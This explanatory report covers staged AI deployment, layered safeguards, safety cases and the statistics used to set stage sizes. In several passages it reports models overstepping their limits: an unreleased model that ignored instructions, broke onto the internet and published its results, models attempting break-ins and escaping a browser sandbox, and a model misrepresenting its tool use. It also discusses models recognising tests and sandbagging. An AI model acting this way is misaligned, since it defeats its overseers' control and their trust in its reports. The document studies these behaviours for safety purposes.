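| Routing: which handling rules apply? | After admission | Comparison with example requests, then a language model's choice |
| Evidence: is there enough to ground an answer? | Before the model writes | A document search with a minimum confidence score |
| Release: may the user see the answer? | Before delivery | Content filters, a comparison of repeated answers and a check against the documents |

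If the admission check rejects a request, no later step runs. Routing sets the instructions for later steps, and the release check receives the documents used to write the answer. The system records each decision and the reason for it, so staff can see which component let a bad answer through.

Zhou and colleagues tested the design on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The design blocked 88% of 200 harmful prompts, compared with 69% for the model alone, but it also blocked 10.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.5%. In a separate test with 400 harmful prompts, they removed checks one at a time. Attacks succeeded 0.25% of the time with the full system and 6.75% without the input check. Removing only the output check changed nothing, but with both checks removed, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time. The output check was therefore a useful backup, although it lowered the success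 rate only when the input check was missing.

They then left the components in place but cut the links between them. When the system recorded admission decisions without enforcing them, it stopped 54% of harmful requests instead of 81.5%. Without the supporting documents, the release check made the right decision 69.5% of the time instead of 96%, mostly because it blocked good answers.

The design admits a request immediately if it matches the list of harmless patterns, regardless of the other two admission checks, so one badly written pattern can let requests bypass both. On a broader test of 600 cases that the researchers assembled themselves, the system handled 83% correctly. For the coding agent, the release decision would have to come before each command runs, because checking the final answer is too late to prevent a file from being deleted.

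### Testing for shared failures

The basic test is to run every layer on the same harmful attempts and count how many get past all of them. Each layer has to judge every attempt, including those another layer would have blocked, because otherwise the developer can't see where their misses overlap. The developer then compares the count with the number expected if the layers were independent, which is the product of their separate miss rates multiplied by the number of attempts. In the example, all three layers should miss about 3 of 3,000 attempts if they are independent, and about 32 if a tenth of their misses have a shared cause. With 300 attempts, the expected counts are 0.3 and 3, which are too close to tell apart reliably.

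Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that attacking each layer separately does not show whether a single attempt can beat them all, because the attempt that beats one layer may be nothing like the attempt that beats another. Testers also need to attack the assembled system. Sorting the attempts by difficulty helps show whether the layers share a flaw or merely fail on the same hard cases.

Developers should also measure how many actions each layer catches that the others miss. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell by a fifth, but the stack as a whole caught nothing new because the judges had already caught those actions. The result depends on whether referring an action to a person counts as a catch. If referrals count as misses, adding the rules to four different sets of three judges caught 86 actions that the judges had let through, and adding a fourth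 judge caught 22. If they count as catches, the figures are 31 and 21. Referrals should count as catches only if somebody is there to review them in time.

A test result also holds only for the models that ran. In 50 of 112 batches sent to one of Yang's judges, the provider answered with an older model than the one requested, and in 36 of those batches the only sign of the switch was a field in the log. A switch like this could leave two layers running on the same model when the developer had built them on different ones. The developer should therefore log which model version produced each verdict and repeat the joint test when the version changes.

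## Deciding what must be in place before each stage

Developers cannot finish every safeguard before the first user arrives, so they have to decide which ones cannot wait. A good rule is to put first the safeguards against harm that nobody can undo, which have to work before the system can affect the people or property at risk. For harm that can be undone, a rough safeguard will do at first, and the developer can refine it during use.

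Learning from live behaviour usually means letting a fault happen at least once. In one session in 200,000, the coding agent deletes files that the user never asked it to touch. If the developer needs two weeks to notice and correct this, about 200 members of the public lose files in the meantime. If the system has kept copies and each user needs ten minutes to restore them, users spend about 33 hours in total recovering their files. Without copies, some of them lose work permanently, and the correction helps only later users.

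OpenAI uses a similar test to choose which dangers its Preparedness Framework tracks. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it, so a company cannot plan to learn from it after release.

The rule should cover only harm that is both permanent and serious, which takes some judgement. Nobody can unsend an email, but an awkward email is not worth delaying a release for. Reversible harm can also become permanent with time. A copy kept for 30 days doesn't help someone who notices a missing file after 40 days. Developers can often make harm reversible, as the copies do, and such measures are worth having from the first day.

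### The rule applied to the coding agent

In the staff stage, the agent could delete any folder if the user gave permission. Under the ordering rule, that was too little protection, because a tired employee could have approved a bad request and permanently lost the folder. The developer should have had the 30-day copies running before the first staff session. It also needed the list of permitted sites by then, because staff projects contain unreleased code and a leak can't be undone. The wording of permission requests could wait, since a badly worded request mostly wastes time.

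The partners bring data that belongs to other companies. The agent can damage a database that a project connects to, and the rule about folders doesn't prevent this. Before the partner stage, the developer should give the agent read-only access to live databases or check that a recent backup exists. The developer can then use the stage to find out which teams need more access.

Opening the agent to the public adds about 200 attempts a week to build malware, which could harm people who never agreed to take part. The classifier therefore has to work from the first day, even though it will wrongly flag about 20,000 harmless sessions a week. Most of those mistakes are reversible, because a blocked user can appeal or rephrase the request, so the developer should start strict and loosen later. OpenAI started strict with GPT-6 Astra and warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards would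 at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. But wrongly blocking someone who is defending a hospital's network during an attack can do lasting damage, which is one reason to give vetted defenders separate access.

A larger gap in the rule is that a developer can apply it only to harms it has thought of. If nobody listed a permanent harm, there will be no specific safeguard against it, and only general limits, such as a sandbox, will help.

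### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's November 2026 scheme applies a similar order to whole models, which move from research to deployment among its staff and then to external deployment. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the next.

During research, OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Sandboxes restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also measures how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour. A model is easier to monitor if it writes its intention to cheat in its reasoning before it cheats.

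*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central service called Control Room that can stop this research. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software running the model checks that number with Control Room before producing output. After an order to stop, output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests until the service returns.

The next stage requires less isolation, because an isolated model can do little practical work. According to ITHome, OpenAI's staff can then connect a model to more of the internet, the company's messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. Monitoring continues, but OpenAI relies more on alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend) and on controls in the surrounding system. Both become even more important when outsiders get access to the model.

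This order is sensible because isolation requires little trust in the model, and the developer can gather evidence of alignment while the isolation holds. But a model that behaves well in a sealed environment may not do so when it has more access, especially if it recognises that it is being tested. Isolation can also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI had isolated the model that reached the internet in September. It then halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

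For the ordering rule, exposure begins when a model can first reach outside systems, which may be months before any customer uses it. Companies can easily overlook this risk during internal deployment because the public is not involved. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. In the other, an unreleased model ignored instructions to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the danger to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people on the ground.

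### Gates tied to capability

A company can also base its requirements for each stage on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to having sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability, which amplifies an existing route to severe harm. If a model has Critical capability, which opens a new route to severe harm, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

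The framework defines both levels in three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
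| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The safeguards OpenAI requires for High capability depend on the area. In biology, it requires protection against misuse before external deployment. In cybersecurity, it also requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment, because such a model could attack OpenAI's own monitoring. In self-improvement, it requires only security controls.

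Capability gates let a developer act before anyone is harmed, but they depend on tests that reveal everything a model can do. If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI's framework calls for a test method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

The measurement can be hard, as it was for Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of the answers. OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and while taking it Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

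OpenAI then had to show that the safeguards were good enough. In tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, with no safeguards active. Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of them, and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but Astra still did not refuse 8.5% of the requests in the first set of tests, which leaves a lot for the other layers of safeguards to stop. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, though its framework still had no written standard for Critical safeguards.

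### Safety cases for the whole life of a system

A reviewer at a gate needs to know what the test results are supposed to prove. A safety case sets this out in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk in a given setting is acceptably low. For the coding agent's move to partners, the claim might be that the agent will not permanently destroy their files. The argument would be that the operating system blocks deletions outside the project and keeps copies of everything deleted inside it. The evidence would include the results of trying to get round the block and trying to restore deleted files. The safety case should also state its assumptions, such as which operating systems the partners use, so that staff notice when the case no longer applies.

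Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly justify only the decision to deploy, after development has finished, and they rest largely on the developer having found no problem in testing. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they survived a test flight. They want AI safety cases to cover earlier choices too, such as changes to training that limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

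They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms what the company already wanted to do. Greenblatt, a critic within AI alignment research, has suggested that safety cases distort how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper case involves collecting evidence of risk throughout development. This holds only if developers look as hard for evidence against their safety claims as for evidence in favour.

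The comparison with aircraft is the weakest part of the argument. Engineers can calculate much of how a wing will behave from its design, but nobody can do that for a large AI model, so developers have to rely more on tests. The argument is much stronger for the permissions, backups and monitoring around the model. These are ordinary engineering, and a developer can justify each choice before it has any test results. A case that continues through the system's life also suits staged deployment, because each stage may disprove one of its assumptions.

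OpenAI has moved some way towards this. As Raj reports, every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, long before anybody considers a release. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, partly to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

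- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions
- demanding tests do not provoke subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Together these claims cover training, testing and live use, much as Feakins and colleagues recommend. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that its gates work as described.

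### How companies staged their releases in 2026

In some of the year's releases, companies restricted access to the whole model, while in others they held back only its most dangerous abilities.

| Model | Who got it first | Main safeguards | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Anthropic warned about Mythos's hacking ability in the spring, then released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June | One model with two sets of safeguards, stricter in Fable 5 | Anthropic took both offline within days to comply with a government order, and now has a successor, Fable 5.2 |
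| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | About 20 government-approved customers in June | Stronger safeguards and a phased release | OpenAI released it to the public and has since replaced it with newer Sol models |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | General users in September, with advanced cyber work only for a small group of testers | Blocks on writing attacks, stricter refusals for risky accounts, and monitors that can stop a task | OpenAI planned wider access for vetted defenders, and released a successor in November |
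| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | A restricted group in September | No public access | Google withheld it from the public "for now" |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | No public release | OpenAI held the model back | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | Paying users and developers in November | Limits on risky cyber requests, and monitoring for unauthorised actions | A version for ordinary chat reached paid plans six days later |

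The US government controlled the first stage for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, a June executive order had set up voluntary vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but officials were still working out the process. OpenAI expected broader availability "in the coming weeks", a timetable that did not specify what finding would keep the model restricted. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, criticised the government's action against Fable 5 on similar grounds. He had reviewed an analysis of research on the model and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models.

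A developer can release one model under two sets of rules, so that most people can use it without access to its most dangerous abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra would review code for security at launch but would not create working attacks. OpenAI planned to open more of this work to trusted users through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. However, every user still reaches a model that has the dangerous ability, and only the safeguards prevent its misuse. Withholding the whole model avoids that risk. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google did this with Argon. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but sold the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol.

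GPT-6.2 reached far more people. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) lists the Astra and Sol models as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and Astra as OpenAI's first public model to reach High in self-improvement. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) reported that OpenAI began offering a version for ordinary conversation on its paid plans on 23 November, six days after the announcement. That version is also rated Critical in cybersecurity, and it came out 12 weeks after OpenAI first gave a model a Critical rating.

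Free users are still waiting, and OpenAI has given them no date, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. In October, by contrast, OpenAI gave GPT-6 to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users. A subscription makes users somewhat easier to trace, but it does not establish what they intend, and companies also have commercial reasons to serve paying customers first, so the paid-first release should not be read mainly as a safety measure.

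### Introducing the safeguard in steps

A developer can also introduce a new safeguard in steps. The safeguard first runs in shadow mode, where it records what it would have done but takes no action. It then moves to advice, where it warns a person who can still go ahead, and finally to blocking.

For example, a classifier meant to catch commands that the coding agent's users would regret might flag 1,000 of 200,000 sessions during a week of shadow mode among the partners. Staff examine 200 of the flagged sessions and find a real problem in 40. At that rate, blocking would have stopped about 200 real problems and 800 harmless sessions. The developer raises the threshold, and the classifier now flags 300 sessions, of which 180 contain a real problem. The new threshold misses about 20 more real problems but avoids interrupting about 680 harmless sessions. The developer can then turn on warnings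 and see whether users heed the correct ones.

In shadow mode, staff cannot tell from the flags what the classifier missed, so they also have to examine a sample of unflagged sessions. The developer also cannot see how people will react to a block, because the classifier is not blocking anything yet. Once it does, some users will rephrase harmless requests, and attackers will look for a way around it.

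A safeguard in shadow mode also protects nobody. The ordering rule allows this for deletions, because the 30-day copies already make them reversible. For malware, the developer should block at the strict setting from the first day and run a looser setting alongside it in shadow mode. Before anyone relies on the looser setting, staff can then see which harmful requests it would have let through.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, propose a phased rollout for a control system that would cover all the AI in a company. At first it would watch AI systems without intercepting anything. Later it would sit between them and the company's data, and permit, modify or deny each action, or refer it to a person, usually within a tenth of a second. They argue that human review is too slow, citing a case in which intruders moved from one machine to another in 27 seconds.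 This supports automatic blocking, but it also means that a fast attack would succeed during the watching phase. Nobody has tested the proposal in use, though they checked the design on paper against three past incidents.

Recidiviz, a nonprofit that makes software for prisons, probation and parole, instead starts by having people check everything, then has them check a smaller share as an automated check proves reliable. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes these phases for a tool that transcribes and summarises officers' meetings.

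| Phase | Officers using the tool | What Recidiviz's reviewers read | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | Everything, within two business days | 20 meetings |
| 2 | Up to 5 | Everything, while an AI system also checks it | 50 meetings |
| 3 | Up to 10 | 10%, including everything flagged | 200 meetings |
| 4 | Up to 20 | A statistically meaningful sample, while the AI system checks everything | None |

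At the weekly limits, reviewers would read the output from 20 meetings in the first phase, 50 in the second and about 20 in the third. The second phase takes the most work but is also the most informative, because people and the AI system judge the same outputs. Before it cuts people's share of the review, Recidiviz can count the errors that only they caught.

Reviewers grade errors by their consequences. A "BAD" output could lead to a wrong official response, such as recording that someone uses drugs when they said they don't. A "PARTIAL" output causes inconvenience or loss of trust. The rates of both errors must fall below a limit before the tool moves to the next phase. The limits get stricter each time, and the tool goes back a phase if there is a sustained rise in errors. Inagaki says that advancing "isn't a judgment call", but does not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot tell how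 strict they are.

Even complete review may come too late, because two business days is long enough for an officer to act on a false record of drug use, which can affect somebody's liberty. To satisfy the ordering rule, Recidiviz would need to have the officer confirm such statements before the note enters the person's file, or delay any decision based on the note until a reviewer has read it.

### When a better model calls for less deployment

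Developers often upgrade the model between stages, and it is natural to assume that a better model deserves wider use. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, presents an economic model in which the opposite can be true. A firm chooses α, how widely it deploys AI, and d, how much it spends on security. The AI's capability is θ, the firm's readiness to use it productively is μ, and λ measures how much damage a security breach causes. The firm's profit is

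π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d.

The first term is the value of using AI, and the second is the growing cost of reorganising work around it. The fraction α/(α + d) is the probability of a breach, which rises with deployment, α, and falls with security spending, d. The damage from a breach is λαθ.

The result depends on the θ in that damage term. Choi assumes that firms get more value from capable AI by giving it more data and authority, and that their controls have not kept up. Under these assumptions, a breach of a more capable system does more harm because the system can reach more.

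For any level of deployment, the firm minimises the combined cost of breaches and security by setting α + d = α√(λθ), as long as λθ is at least 1. Putting this back into the profit function gives the best level of deployment:

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

Greater capability raises the first term but also the amount subtracted at the end. While θ is smaller than λ, the subtraction grows faster, and a better system lowers the best level of deployment. These are the results when μ is 4:

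| Capability (θ) | Best deployment with no security risk | With severe breaches (λ = 4) | With milder breaches (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 13 | 2 | 8 |

When breaches are severe, quadrupling capability halves the best level of deployment, which doesn't recover until capability reaches 9. Controls that limit the damage of a breach prevent this drop. Controls that stop the AI's access from growing with its capability also prevent it, because the damage then no longer depends on capability. If breaches also hurt people outside the firm, the range of capability in which society would be better off with less deployment is even wider.

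Choi treats the link between capability and access as a condition that holds in some firms. The evidence for this link is indirect. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 74% of organisations said they gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, but that does not show that more capable agents get more excess access. Choi's model has only one period, so the firm cannot start small and learn. A breach in the model is an average financial loss, with no extra weight for permanent harm. In the example with severe breaches, the firm's profit falls from 2 to 0.5 as capability rises from 1 to 4. A real firm could avoid that fall by keeping the older system or giving the new one less access, but the model allows neither.

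If an upgrade made the coding agent good enough to manage live databases, its developer could give every user the new version with the old read-only access. Once tested backups were in place, the developer could grant write access, starting with a small group of partners.

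## Setting the size and length of a stage

A rare failure can easily be missed in a small group of users, so a stage without observed failures is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The developer can use the number of sessions it observed to calculate how weak that evidence is.

### What a clean week can rule out

Suppose a failure has the same probability, p, in every session. The probability of seeing no failure in n sessions is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants the highest p that still fits a clean record, and by convention takes the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

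(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, after n sessions without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far lower than this bound.

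The coding agent's partner stage has 200,000 sessions a week. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions has an 18% chance of appearing in a week. If a week passes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/200,000, or 15 in a million, which would allow up to 300 failures a week in the 20 million public sessions. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer needs 3 million sessions without a failure, which takes 15 weeks at the partner stage.

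| Stage | Sessions a week | Upper bound after one clean week | Weekly failures this allows at public scale | Clean time needed for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 6,000 | 300 weeks |
| Partners | 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 300 | 15 weeks |
| Public | 20 million | 1 in 6.7 million | 3 | About 25 hours |

These times assume that the developer notices every failure. If monitoring detects only half of them, the partners need 30 clean weeks. No number of clean weeks is enough for a failure that monitoring cannot detect.

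A single failure also lengthens the stage. With one failure in n sessions, the 95% upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the partners would need 24 weeks instead of 15. The developer should restart the count after fixing the fault, because the earlier sessions tested a different system. Few companies would wait that long. GPT-6 Astra reached general users in September and had a successor in November, so a 15-week stage would have lasted longer than the gap between the two releases.

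### When early users differ from later ones

The rule of three assumes that sessions are independent and that later users resemble the early ones. Both assumptions usually fail in staged deployment.

The partners' 200,000 weekly sessions come from only 10,000 people, most of whom work on the same project all week. Suppose the agent deletes files only in projects with an unusual folder layout, and does so nearly every time it works on one. The sessions then provide only 10,000 independent tests, one per user. If no deletions occur, the upper bound on the share of users affected is 3 in 10,000, or 300 people among a million, and some of them could lose files repeatedly. Another week with the same partners would add almost no information about this kind of failure, so the developer has to admit new users to learn more.

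Differences between groups can hide failures too. Suppose a fault affects only an old operating system, which accounts for 1% of partner sessions and 10% of public ones. Only 30,000 of the 3 million clean partner sessions ran on that system, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The public runs 2 million sessions on it each week, so up to 200 could fail. Using its overall bound of one in a million, the developer would have expected at most 20 failures a week across all public sessions.

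A developer can avoid much of this problem by choosing early users at random from the people who will eventually get the system. But companies often start with staff and vetted partners because they are less likely to misuse it, so their behaviour is poor evidence about people who will misuse it. For example, a partner stage that passes without problems is almost no evidence about malware requests, since few partners make any. One compromise is to release the system to a small random sample of the public after the partner stage.

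### Letting a calculation set the pace

The length of a stage mostly determines how much the developer learns, while its size determines how much can go wrong before the developer reacts. If a failure occurs at rate p and the developer takes d weeks to notice and correct it, a stage with s sessions a week produces p × s × d failures in the meantime. A developer that will accept at most H failures should therefore keep the stage to

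s = H/(p × d)

sessions a week, using the upper bound for p.

Suppose the coding agent's developer takes two weeks to correct a fault and will accept ten cases of recoverable file loss. After one clean week with the partners, the formula allows about 333,000 sessions a week, or 17,000 users. After 15 clean weeks, it allows 5 million sessions a week, or 250,000 users. Going straight from the partners to a million users would require 12 million clean sessions, or 60 weeks of partner use. If the developer adds a stage of 250,000 users after week 15, it collects the remaining 9 million sessions in less than two weeks. A few intermediate stages can therefore save most of a year, provided the new users are similar enough for their sessions to be counted with the partners'.

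Ordinary software companies have long released updates in steps. Apple's App Store offers developers a fixed seven-day schedule, and Google's store lets them set their own (Li, Mao and Bojinov, *Balancing Risk and Reward*, 2023). Many firms also use controlled rollout, which means running an experiment at each step. They give the update to a random part of the group and compare those users with the rest. *Safe Velocity* (Xia and colleagues, 2019) describes Microsoft's version, in which the company runs such an experiment in each successive "ring" of users and sets criteria for passing it. The comparison separates the effects of the update from everything else that happened that week. If an outage at a popular code-hosting site causes the coding agent's tasks to fail, users of the old version will have the same trouble.

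Li and colleagues go further and let an algorithm choose the size of each step. The company first decides how much total harm it will accept from the release, measured on a scale such as lost revenue or wasted minutes. This is the risk budget. It also sets a tolerance, which is the acceptable probability of exceeding the budget. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It divides the tolerance among the stages. With a 5% tolerance and ten equal stages, each stage gets about 0.5%.
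2. It estimates the average outcome with and without the update from all the results so far, along with the uncertainty in each estimate.
3. It estimates how much of the budget the release has already used. Nobody can observe this directly, because nobody knows how the people who got the update would have fared without it.
4. It finds the largest group for which the probability of exceeding the budget stays within that stage's tolerance. This only requires solving a quadratic equation.
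5. It gives the update to that many randomly chosen users, up to half of the population, or to nobody if no group is small enough. It then adds the new results and repeats the process.

For example, suppose an update to the coding agent wastes users' time, and 8,000 minutes of the budget remain. The estimated loss is 2 minutes per user, with a standard error of 0.5. At a tolerance of 0.5%, the developer has to plan for a loss of about 3.3 minutes, so it can admit about 2,400 users. If more data halves the standard error, it can admit about 3,000, even though the estimated loss has not changed. (This leaves out the variation between users and the uncertainty about what the release has already cost.)

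The researchers ran 5,000 simulated releases for each of several patterns of outcomes, with a tolerance of 5%. For four patterns, the releases exceeded the budget only about 1.2% of the time. They also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn, simulating individual users from group statistics. The schedule LinkedIn's staff chose by judgement roughly matched one the algorithm produced when it saved part of the budget for later stages.

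The algorithm failed in the fifth pattern, where the update became more harmful at every stage. It estimates the next stage's harm from earlier stages, so it admitted too many people. This is a serious weakness for AI systems, because later users may be less careful than early ones, and an agent that keeps notes may change over time.

The method also suits frequent, modest losses better than rare disasters. If nobody has yet lost a file, the measured average loss and its variation are both zero, so a rapid expansion would look safe. A developer could use the method to limit wasted time or false positives, and use the rule of three to cap the size of each stage for rare failures.

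### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Waiting for a rare failure takes a long time because each session shows only whether the failure occurred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring the probability that the model will give a harmful answer to it. A model that refuses a request once may comply in one of the next thousand attempts. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, none looks dangerous, but there is a 63% chance that at least one will produce one.

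Most of the risk usually comes from the few most dangerous queries, and a larger deployment will contain worse ones than a small test did. The researchers convert each query's probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that the score exceeded by only one query in n should rise in a straight line with ln n. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

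Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. If p is that chance, the tenfold increase in queries has multiplied −ln p by two thirds. If the pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a chance of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. Developers could forecast this rise from a test of 1,000 queries, even though such a test could easily produce no harmful answers.

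The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin for deciding how many people to admit.

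The coding agent's move from partners to the public multiplies its weekly sessions by 100, which is within the range Jones and colleagues tested. They did not go beyond a factor of 1,000, and their test and deployment queries came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when they see what works. The method can also require many samples. In the most realistic experiment, they drew 100 answers to each query, and sometimes 500, which is manageable for short answers but takes a lot of compute for an agent that works on a task for an hour.

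### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried a different approach, which it calls Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counts the known kinds. The researchers use the resulting rates to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in these ways after release, then check the forecasts by repeating the count on real conversations.

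The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. Its simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of a type of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble for earlier models, were right in 7 of 13.

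Predicting the exact rates was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rate. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the simulation with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but it was no better overall. It did better where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases. A developer most needs to know about those cases but can't tell beforehand which they will be.

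The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming no change would have given a forecast of 11, about a third of the real rate. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000 at a gate, the model would have passed based on the simulation, even though its real rate was more than three times the limit. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated setup and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

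The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The results could not have influenced the new forecasts, but OpenAI did not have those forecasts when it decided to release the model. The March forecasts, which predated the release, beat the usual tests by a margin that could easily have been chance (p = 0.13).

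The simulation has a clearer advantage in looking like real use. The researchers gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment. Williams and colleagues report these results:

| Setting | Transcripts that the separate copy called a test | Cases where the model's own reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
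|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |

The first measure shows how recognisable the transcripts are when a model is asked about them, not whether the model suspected a test while working. The second covers only suspicions the model wrote down. Both still suggest that replayed conversations are much less recognisable than purpose-built tests.

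For a coding agent, the simulation also has to imitate files, commands and websites, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. OpenAI had another language model invent the responses to the agent's commands, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. When a model was given a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one, it at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services, that share rose to 49.5%, close to chance. But in a later post on measuring alignment, OpenAI warned that inconsistencies in simulated responses can still reveal that the environment is artificial, and that better models notice them more easily.

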